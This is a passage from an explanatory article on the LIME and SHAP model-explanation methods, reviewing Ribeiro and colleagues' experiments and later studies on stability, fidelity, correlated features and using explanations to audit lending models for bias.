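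Part of LIME's lead comes from how the researchers defined the simulated reader. Greedy and random explanations have no weights, so their reader distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a bad word. If a quarter of all words are bad, ten random words will include at least one about 94% of the time, so this reader distrusted nearly every prediction. Parzen is the fairer comparison because its reader followed the same rule as LIME's. On the random forest, the most complex model in the test, Parzen was only about two points behind LIME.

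The remaining simulation was about choosing between models. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so it helped to predict the label. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes and was useless. The researchers trained pairs of random forests until they had a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other, too close to show which model was better, but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

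The simulated reader looked at a limited number of explanations, marked any artificial feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, readers chose correctly more often with LIME than with greedy explanations. SP-LIME did best, especially when the reader saw only a few cases, while Parzen was barely better than guessing.

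The readers in these last two simulations always recognised a bad feature when they saw one, which is realistic for a leaked patient ID but much less so for a proxy such as postcode.

### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

The tests with people used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. With the headers removed, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often.

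Held-out accuracy could not expose this. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an article for general readers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note that "posting" was in almost 20% of the test examples too, and only two of those were about Christianity. Browsing the posts did not reliably expose it either. In an earlier study they cite, participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this dataset without noticing the problem. Many researchers had also published classifiers with the same weakness.

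The researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject to estimate how well the classifier would do on other text. They trained a second classifier on the posts after manually removing many of the misleading features.

| Classifier | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would get 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion, but anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would still have picked it.

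The researchers then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with up to six words per explanation. They then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The task had four versions, with 100 people in each. The table gives the percentage who chose the cleaned classifier, as Ribeiro reports it.

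| How the documents were chosen | Greedy explanations | LIME explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68% | 75% |
| By submodular pick | 80% | 89% |

People did well in every version, and most said they had decided by noticing that one classifier used more meaningful words. The evidence that LIME itself made the difference is weaker. LIME beat greedy explanations by 7 and 9 points, but the chi-squared values for these differences are 1.2 and 3.1, both below the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. Choosing the documents well raised LIME's result from 75% to 89%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (chi-squared 6.6). Ribeiro's summary compares the 89% with a "baseline" of 68%, but the two results differ in both the explanations used and the way the documents were chosen.

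The experiment also had no group that read the documents without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations added to what people would have worked out for themselves. The workers knew they were comparing two classifiers and had to name the better one, whereas an auditor usually has one model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

### Deleting words to improve a classifier

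Another group of workers tried to repair the original newsgroup classifier. Each saw ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier.

Ten people did the first round, producing ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. The workers never saw the web pages that the researchers used to measure the results. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three people behind each final classifier spent just under 11 minutes in total.

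According to Ribeiro, accuracy on the web pages rose from 57% to 74%. The researchers' own cleaning, done without explanations, reached 69.0%. When SP-LIME chose the documents, workers deleted about 200 words per path, compared with 157 for randomly chosen documents, and the resulting classifiers were better. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose each of 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68. When someone chose words badly in the first round, workers in later rounds tended to make up for it.

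This is the paper's most practical result, because it measures the model's performance instead of people's opinions of it. Even after the deletions, the classifier still mislabeled about a quarter of the web pages. The experiment also had no comparison group that deleted words from a plain vocabulary list, so some of the gain may have come from asking people which words relate to religion, not from the explanations. The fault was also easy to fix by deleting words, because each misleading clue was a separate, unnecessary word, while overlapping proxies would be harder to delete.

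### Huskies and wolves

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A logistic regression, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network, learned to tell the animals apart by the background. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

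According to Ribeiro, the 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had misclassified a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of snow, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

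| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small, but the rise in mentions of snow is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The cause of the rise is harder to establish.

The same students answered twice, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that they had missed something. The photographs also gave strong clues, since both errors fitted the snow theory and 12 students had already suggested it. LIME probably helped the others, because it highlighted the snow they had missed, but the experiment can't show how many of the 13 extra mentions were due to it.

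The students also did not see explanations of a sound classifier. If explanations make people suspicious of any model, good or bad, trust would have fallen in the same way. To show that explanations help people tell good models from bad, an experiment must include both kinds and not tell participants which they are seeing. Later researchers ran blinded tests.

Explanations can also increase trust, and the paper presents this as a benefit. Inception labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that this should raise a reader's trust in the network despite the error, since the reason was sensible. In bias detection, the same reaction could lead someone to trust a biased model, because a proxy for a protected attribute can also look like a sensible reason.

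A person can notice a fault in a model and still trust it. After seeing the explanations, 25 of the 27 students mentioned snow and 3 still trusted the classifier, so at least one student did both.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt the experiment without participants, training a logistic regression on 20 small photographs. For the two pictures that the new classifier classified as wolves, LIME highlighted mostly white patches, several of them in the lower half, where the snow was. The flaw was therefore visible again, but the explanations were volatile and depended heavily on the sampling settings. Van Busschbach concluded that this volatility would keep LIME from finding subtler biases accurately. The replication was tiny, and its classifier got three of its ten test photographs wrong. Still, it bears on the claim, which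 Ribeiro and colleagues argued for but did not test, that weighting the perturbations by distance makes LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise".

### Predicting what a model will do

Ribeiro's dissertation reports a further study that tested understanding more directly. It compared LIME with anchors, a newer method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule. The rule's conditions nearly guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always classify it as positive.

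Twenty-six students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases and could answer "I don't know". The table shows how often they were right when they gave an answer, for a model of census incomes and a model of reoffending.

| Explanations seen | Income | Reoffending |
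|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 83.1% |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 98.1% |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 72.9% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 95.8% |

LIME helped with the income model. With the reoffending model, students who had seen two LIME explanations did worse than students who had seen none, although both groups gave an answer in 63% of cases. The groups were small, so the exact figures are weak evidence. But Ribeiro offers a good reason why LIME might mislead people in this way. A weight holds only near the case it explains, and the explanation doesn't show how far away it stops applying. For example, the word "not" pushes the prediction up in "not bad" and down in "not good". A reader who has seen only one of those explanations may apply it to the other phrase.

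A reader can tell whether an anchor applies by checking its conditions, but anchors often do not apply. After seeing one anchor, students gave an answer in 43% of the income cases and 25% of the reoffending cases, compared with 89% and 55% after seeing one LIME explanation.

### From spurious words to fairness

Singh, a co-author of the 2016 paper, soon used discrimination as an example in *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of slides for a talk about LIME. In this invented case, a refused loan applicant asks for the reasons. The answer begins "35% of my decision is based on your race", then gives 20% to income and 15% to savings. This is the easiest kind of bias for LIME to reveal, because the imagined model takes race as an input. The experiments described later in the slides, including the snow detector and the newsgroup classifiers, test whether people understand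 a model, and none of them measures discrimination.

Ribeiro's dissertation gives a real example from the reoffending model in the study of anchors. According to one rule, the model would predict rearrest for an unmarried black man with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Being white was one of the conditions in another rule, which predicted no rearrest. Ribeiro concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions, because race and gender featured so prominently. The rules are good evidence that the model used race directly. They do not show how many people would have received a different prediction if their race had been different, or how the model's errors were divided between black and white defendants.

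By 2023 some writers were claiming much more. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, a survey of the field, concluded that explanation methods can "ensure fairness" and are the foundation of every part of responsible AI. The 2016 experiments do not support these conclusions. They showed that people can often recognise an irrelevant word or a patch of snow when an explanation points to it.

Ribeiro explained in a 2018 dissertation why fairness needs a different kind of test. Whether a model treats members of different protected classes alike, other things being equal, is "not a property of individual units, but of pairs or sets of individuals". Ribeiro therefore proposed a separate measure that checks relationships between a model's predictions. Ribeiro wrote that this measure could cover fairness, but tested it only on logical consistency, such as whether a model that counts two people in a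 picture also says that five of them are men.

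## Checking whether an explanation is reliable

Before treating an explanation as evidence of bias, an auditor needs to know whether it is stable, meaning it stays much the same when recomputed, and whether it has fidelity, meaning it matches what the model does. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the two-feature example, a wide kernel would hide the postcode on every run, even though the postcode decided the case. Most of the checks below need only the model's scores and some typical records, but the last also needs each person's group.

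### Repeating the explanation with new seeds

LIME's perturbations depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. The simplest check is to run LIME on the same case about ten times with different seeds and compare the feature weights. If postcode ranks second in one run and sixth in the next, its rank is mostly due to chance.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's weights settle on fixed values as the number of perturbed copies grows. In their proof, the number needed rises with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. Weights for rare categories are especially noisy. If only about 100 of 5,000 copies keep the applicant's postcode, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. If the postcode adds 0.03 to the risk score, its weight will fall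 between −0.01 and 0.07 in most runs. With 80,000 copies, the range would narrow to about 0.02 to 0.04.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often the feature with the largest weight changes when an explanation is refitted on a new sample. The test used 250 predictions by a random forest trained on the Adult census data. For each person, Burger drew 1,500 records from similar real people and fitted a surrogate with LIME's procedure, then repeated the process with a new draw. The top feature changed in 8% of cases.

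The amount of noise also depends on the model. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports a test in which each LIME explanation of models for energy systems was repeated ten times. The explanations were very consistent for fault detection. For a neural network that predicted energy use, they varied more when a case lay near the boundary between building types. A straight-line formula probably fits badly there, and its errors become noise in the weights. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a stability index that penalises changes among the top-ranked features most heavily. On business data that included German credit records, LIME scored lower than SHAP. LIME's explanations were most stable for random forests and least stable for LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees.

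A related check is whether the explanation stays similar when the case, rather than the random seed, changes slightly. Default tabular LIME can fail this check because it uses only the range each value falls in. Two applicants whose incomes differ by £1 can fall on either side of a boundary between ranges and get quite different explanations, even if the model gives them the same score. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this could explain some of the instability other researchers have observed. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) calls consistency between similar cases "regularity" and measures it on real neighbouring records, separately from stability across random draws.

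Repetition only catches random error. If LIME's settings make it miss a proxy, more perturbations will make it miss the proxy more consistently.

### Measuring the fit close to the case

A surrogate can be stable and still approximate the model poorly. The usual check is R², which measures how well the surrogate fits the model's scores overall. The energy study, for example, averaged R² over all its test cases. A high average can include individual explanations that fit poorly, and even an explanation with a high R² can fit poorly near the case it explains.

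Burger demonstrated this with a neural network trained on artificial data with two features. Burger took 50 points where the network was almost undecided between two classes, generated 3,000 perturbations around each, and fitted a simple surrogate to the network's decisions. Burger then compared the surrogate's probabilities with the network's on 4,500 new perturbations per point.

| Distance from the case | Share of perturbations | Mean squared error |
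|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The overall error is the average of the three regional errors, weighted by their shares of the perturbations:

0.043 × 0.109 + 0.174 × 0.084 + 0.783 × 0.044 ≈ 0.054

More than three-quarters of the perturbations were in the outer region, where the surrogate did best, so the overall figure mostly measures how well it does on inputs unlike the case. For the case itself, the surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average.

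Burger also calculated a score called Target-Model Skill:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error / squared error of a constant prediction)

Skill measures how much better the surrogate imitates the network than a constant prediction does. The constant was the network's average probability over the perturbations used for fitting. A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the network exactly, and 0 means it is no better than the constant. Mean skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 near the case being explained.

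This was a hard test, because Burger chose points on the decision boundary, where the network's probabilities can change quickly. The test also used a logistic regression as the surrogate, while LIME normally fits a linear formula. But applicants who narrowly miss a loan are also on a decision boundary, and a small difference in treatment could have changed their result. An auditor should therefore compare the surrogate's score for the applicant with the model's, and separately measure the surrogate's fit on close perturbations that were not used to train it.

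More flexible surrogates can reduce the error. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) tested a variant called HF-LIME on several datasets and three kinds of model. HF-LIME imitated the models significantly better than LIME on every combination, and its error varied less between cases. These results are good evidence of higher fidelity, but they do not show that a reader would be more likely to notice a proxy.

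### Varying the kernel width

LIME draws its perturbations before it weights them, so an auditor can refit the surrogate at several kernel widths without querying the model again.

When the kernel is very wide, all copies count almost equally. For a numerical column, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula then reduces to a simple subtraction:

weight = (average score of copies that keep the applicant's range) − (average score of the other copies)

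Suppose copies in the applicant's income range have an average risk score of 0.49, and the rest average 0.37. Income gets a weight of 0.12, the difference between the two. Because tabular LIME draws the other columns in the same way for everyone, every applicant in that income range would get the same weight for income, whether or not they had missed a payment.

A very narrow kernel leaves too little data for the fit. If an application has ten numerical columns, only about one copy in a million keeps the applicant's range in all ten. A sample of 5,000 will probably contain no such copy, so the few nearest copies determine the fit. The software's mild penalty on large weights also starts to pull all the weights towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default width satisfactory because it is wide enough to avoid these problems. They also note that once the kernel is wide enough,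 its exact width hardly matters, because every copy has nearly the same weight.

If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas give the same weights at every width, apart from random noise. So if the weight on a postcode score changes more between widths than between seeds, the score's effect probably depends on other features. The auditor can then look for the applicants to whom the score matters most.

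No single width suits every model. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is especially hard to choose when there are many features. It also reports that LIME had difficulty identifying the locally important features of a piecewise model, which follows different rules in different regions.

### Examining correlated features

Tabular LIME varies features separately even when they are correlated, as loan size and monthly repayment are, so some of its perturbations describe loans that no bank would offer. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can also produce a model that relies on either one, with almost no difference in accuracy.

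To isolate the effect of correlation on the explanations, Burger took real records similar to each of the 250 people in the Adult data and shuffled every column separately, which kept each column's values but broke the links between columns. The leading feature changed in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8% for a fresh draw without shuffling. The surrogate's mean squared error on the 50 most similar real people hardly changed, at 0.0064 before shuffling and 0.0066 after. Two surrogates can therefore imitate a model about equally well but rank different features first, and a measure of fit will not show which ranking to believe.

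LIME's own sampler produced a larger change, giving a different leading feature from the real records in 90% of cases and raising the error on real neighbours to 0.0172. A detector of unusual records flagged 36% of LIME's perturbations, compared with 10% of real records not used to build it. LIME's sampler also spread the perturbations differently, so correlation was not the only cause. Testing on real neighbours favours a surrogate fitted to similar records, but it is a sensible test if the auditor wants to know how the model treats plausible applicants.

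*ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the LIME variants that try to improve the sampling, and Burger's results suggest that sampling from realistic records can raise fidelity. An outside auditor may not have such records, though. Perturbations can also be unrealistic even when they preserve correlations. In another test on the Adult data, Burger added random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses, whether or not the noise preserved correlations. For someone with no gains or losses, independent noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 1 − ½ × ½ = 75% of copies. An auditor can detect such records by listing the permitted values and counting the perturbations that fall outside them.

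#### The Bank of England simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested explanations on data whose true structure they knew. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and weakly correlated in the other (median absolute correlation about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the weights gave the features' true order of importance.

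The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features using LIME, SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance. Partial dependence shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature, while permutation importance shuffles a feature and measures how much accuracy falls. They compared each ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. They repeated the simulation 500 times.

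With independent features, agreement for the ten most important features was close to 1. With correlated features, median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and model, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no real importance moved up.

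The simulation compares explanations with the process that generated the data, so it doesn't measure fidelity to the model. Suppose repayment depends on income, but spending follows income so closely that the model learns to use spending instead. An explanation that ranks spending first is faithful to the model, yet this test would count it as an error. A low score could therefore come from the model, the explanation or both. An auditor asking whether a lender's model uses postcode needs an explanation that is faithful to the model. The simulation is more relevant to someone who wants to claim that postcode affects repayment.

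People often mistake an explanation of a model for evidence about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. In the paper's simulations, explanations often failed to match the true effects even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. One reason, for SHAP, is that a feature's SHAP value depends on how far the person is from the average on that feature, so an important feature can get almost no credit for someone who is typical.

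#### Interchangeable features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" means that the ranking survives retraining the model, and "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. The core of the proof is that when two features are interchangeable, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking must then either change between the models, which makes it unstable, or stay the same, which makes it unfaithful to one of them. Declaring a tie avoids this choice but makes the ranking incomplete.

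A SHAP audit for proxy discrimination can reach opposite results depending on the training seed, according to one study that found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For example, if a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio were retrained 20 times on the same data, SHAP could rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the other half.

One proposal is to average SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced the rate of reversals in the feature ranking to below 1%. Interchangeable features tie in the averaged ranking. The average is useful for describing what models trained on the data tend to rely on. But a bank refuses an applicant with one particular model, and if that model relies on postcode, an average over 25 others could understate that reliance. An audit of a deployed model should explain that model, and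 the auditor should repeat it after each retraining.

Another option is to give one attribution to a whole group of related features. Cickovic and Serafino recommend groups such as credit behaviour and socioeconomic status, although their simulation did not test them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can. However, grouping can make bias harder to detect, because a group called "financial circumstances" could contain both income and a proxy for ethnicity. Cickovic and Serafino also warn that when there are many features, defining meaningful groups can become a research task in itself.

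### Comparing methods

Running SHAP alongside LIME can show whether a result depends on one method's assumptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which different methods gave widely different explanations. A disagreement between SHAP and LIME does not show which is wrong, because they measure different things.

Agreement between methods is also only weak evidence that an explanation is right. Tabular LIME and the usual simplified version of SHAP both ignore correlations between features, so they can make the same mistake. Ragodos and colleagues tried combining SHAP and LIME explanations of the same model to get closer to the true effects in the data, but this was not effective.

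*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) explains why some attributions can mislead even when they are calculated perfectly. Its results cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score over the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and Caraker and colleagues use "complete" to mean something else. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own effect alone.

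Suppose a model determines an applicant's risk score from income alone, and the score is 0.60 against a baseline average of 0.40. A method that satisfies completeness must attribute the whole difference, 0.20, to income, whether earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the method also satisfies linearity, the same problem arises in additive models with many features.

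Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, users of these attributions cannot be sure of answering such questions better than by random guessing. This is a worst-case result, because it requires a rule for interpreting attributions to work for every model in the class. But they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not confined to artificial models.

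The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME does not satisfy completeness. However, local methods like LIME may still give wrong answers about changes beyond the neighbourhood they describe. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times to answer it. To find out whether a different postcode would change an applicant's score, an auditor can change the postcode and check the new score, which is more direct than interpreting an attribution.

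Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation tells someone about a model beyond the prediction itself. They assume that the person knows what type of model it is, such as a decision tree, and has seen its prediction for one case. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could classify other cases.

By this definition, SHAP explanations of decision trees are uninformative if the trees can have any depth, because deep enough trees can match any given SHAP values and still treat other applicants in any way that was possible before the explanation. Gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes with each feature, are also uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the score could change direction just beyond the case being explained. Both results hold for any finite number of explanations. Explanations become informative when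 the model is simpler, such as a shallow tree or a function with limits on its steepness and curvature.

Günther and colleagues mention LIME only as a variant of the gradient, and their results extend to explanations computable from the gradient alone. Default tabular LIME sorts values into ranges and averages over a wide area, so the results are suggestive but do not apply to it directly. Günther and colleagues also accept that uninformative explanations may not be a serious problem for developers who are exploring or debugging a model. An auditor who needs firm conclusions should ask the owner how complex the model is. A guaranteed limit on tree depth, or on how quickly the score can change, makes the same explanation more useful.

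All these checks are meant to catch honest mistakes. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that a post hoc explanation that shows no bias cannot prove a model is fair if its owner wants to mislead.

### Comparing fidelity between groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average but much less accurate for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often explanations reproduced a model's yes-or-no decisions for different groups. Their four datasets covered income, passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. The table gives their results for LIME explanations of neural networks, averaged over five runs.

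| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst-served group's shortfall from the overall average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 6.9 points | 20.6 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

The gaps were large in two datasets and small in the others. When the model was a logistic regression, no gap exceeded 2.4 points, probably because a linear surrogate can closely approximate a nearly linear model. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so checking only the smallest group may not be enough.

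Differences in fidelity between groups can also distort an estimate of bias. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that a demographic parity difference calculated from the explanations is off from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. The bank's model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a gap of 18 points. If the surrogates understate approvals by 8 points for group A and overstate them by 4 for group B, their approval rates are 52% and 46%, and the gap appears to be only 6 points, below the conventional limit of 10.

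One possible cause of the gaps between groups in how often explanations match a model's decisions is that the features reveal people's group, which lets the model behave in a different and more complicated way for some groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten features that carried almost no information about sex in the intensive-care data, the gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. This test used surrogates for the whole model, not LIME. Using fewer features in the explanations also widened the gaps for both LIME and SHAP.

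The researchers tried to reduce LIME's gaps by fitting each surrogate twice, giving extra weight the second time to the examples that the first fit got wrong. This helped with the neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending dataset, and some gaps of one or two points remained. Making the models themselves fairer reduced most of the gaps in surrogates for the whole model but did not remove them. The researchers recommend telling users about any remaining gaps, because there may be no single solution that works everywhere.

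In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six explanation methods on logistic regressions and neural networks, using data on German credit, student performance and reoffending. They compared explanation quality between men and women in the credit and student data, and between racial groups in the reoffending data. Besides measuring fidelity, they checked whether explanations changed between random seeds or after small changes to the input, and counted the features in each explanation.

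Of 162 comparisons, 18.5% showed a statistically significant difference between groups. The rate was 29.6% for SHAP and 11.1% for LIME. LIME's rate is only weak evidence that it treats groups unequally, because it represents three of 27 tests, and chance alone would produce one or two at the 5% level. The overall rate is too high to dismiss as chance, but about a third of the significant results concerned the number of features. Dai and colleagues point out that such a difference is not necessarily a fault, because the model may really use more features for one group.

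The two studies seem to disagree about SHAP because they measure different things. Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gaps for SHAP when it used all the features, because its values always add up to the model's score. Dai and colleagues added noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and measured how much the prediction moved. SHAP can reproduce everyone's score exactly and still be worse at identifying the most important features for one group. The second measure is more relevant to an auditor who reads only the top few features.

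Similar gaps can occur with other kinds of explanation. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied a system that rates surgeons' skill from video and highlights the frames that mattered most. They compared its highlights with those of trained human raters and found that the system's were less reliable for some groups of surgeons than for others. Training the system on the human highlights made its explanations more reliable and reduced the differences between groups.

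## Testing a model for bias with explanations

To test how a model treats whole groups, an auditor needs explanations for many people and a rule for combining them.

Testers can easily conclude too much from a handful of cases. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers used a random forest to imitate COMPAS, then ran LIME on two defendants whom COMPAS had rated high risk. LIME identified race and age as influential for both defendants, with little variation between runs. The paper concluded that COMPAS probably used demographic features, and called for further investigation. But two cases cannot show how often race matters. The imitation may also have used race as a stand-in for information that only COMPAS had, so the explanations are better evidence about the imitation than about COMPAS.

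### Ranking features across many cases

The simplest test is to explain every case, combine the attributions for each feature, and see where the protected attribute ranks. The result depends on whether the auditor keeps the signs of the attributions when combining them. Suppose sex adds 0.05 to every woman's risk score and subtracts 0.05 from every man's. If the sample has equal numbers of women and men, the signed attributions for sex average to zero, while their absolute values average to 0.05.

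| Method of averaging | Women | Men | Everyone (half women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Ignore the signs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Averaging the signed weights over everyone would put sex at the bottom of the ranking. Averaging their absolute values would show that sex matters, but not whom it harms. Averaging the signed weights within each group shows both. A rank also doesn't show the size of the effect, since the third-ranked feature could have a weight of 0.20 in one model and 0.002 in another.

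### Splitting a gap between groups

SHAP values can do more than rank features, because each applicant's values add up to the difference between their score and the baseline. Averaging over a group gives

mean score = baseline + sum of the features' mean SHAP values

If both groups have the same baseline, subtracting one group's equation from the other's cancels the baseline. The gap in mean scores then equals the sum of the gaps in each feature's mean SHAP value.

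Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups apply to the bank. The model's average risk score is 0.34 for group A and 0.46 for group B, and the baseline is the overall average, 0.40.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Postcode | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| Missed payments | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Mean risk score | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

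Postcode therefore accounts for half the gap of 0.12. If the auditor had compared each applicant with the average of their own group, the baselines would have been 0.34 and 0.46. Each applicant's SHAP values would then have summed to zero on average within each group, so the features would have explained none of the gap.

This calculation splits a gap in scores, which can differ from a gap in approvals. To split the approval gap, the auditor can compute SHAP values for the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0.

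LIME weights need not add up in this way, because LIME's formula also has an intercept, which varies between applicants, and does not always match the model's score. The gap between groups therefore has two extra parts:

gap in mean scores = gaps in mean weights + gap in mean intercepts + gap in mean errors

If the groups' mean weights for postcode, missed payments and income differed by 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, those differences would account for 0.08 of the 0.12 gap, leaving 0.04 not attributed to any feature. An auditor can still compare mean LIME weights between groups, but should not present the differences as shares of the gap.

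Even an exact split does not show which part of the gap is unjustified. The 0.06 from postcode might reflect local unemployment, ethnicity or both. The 0.05 from missed payments looks more defensible, unless lenders were quicker to report late payments by people in group B.

The auditor can learn a little more by comparing people with the same payment record. If one missed payment adds 0.10 in both groups, the gap probably comes from one group having missed more payments. If it adds 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B, the model is combining missed payments with something else that differs between the groups.

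### Testing whether explanations reveal someone's group

Another approach tests whether a person's group can be predicted from the explanation alone. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) define equal treatment as independence between a model's explanations and people's group membership. To test for it, they compute SHAP values for people whose group they know. They then train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict the group from those values without using the protected attribute, and measure its AUC on people it wasn't trained on.

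If the explanations contain no information about group, every inspector has a true AUC of 0.5. A result clearly above 0.5 therefore shows that the explanations differ between groups. A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they do not differ, because a better inspector might find a difference. Mougan and colleagues use AUC instead of accuracy because groups often differ in size. If 90% of applicants belong to one group, an inspector that always guesses that group is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

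This test can find differences that cancel out in the scores. Suppose postcode adds 0.05 to everyone's risk score in group A and subtracts 0.05 in group B, while missed payments do the reverse. Everyone scores 0.40, so demographic parity is perfect, but the inspector can identify each person's group without error. Checking only the protected attribute's SHAP value would miss the difference. Mougan and colleagues prove that checking this value is enough for a linear model with independent features, and give a counterexample with dependent ones.

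The test also differs from Ceccon and colleagues' check of the inputs for proxies. If a dataset contains a strong proxy that the model ignores, a test of the inputs would flag it but a test of the explanations would not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the test with versions that use the inputs, the predictions or both, and tries LIME in place of Shapley values.

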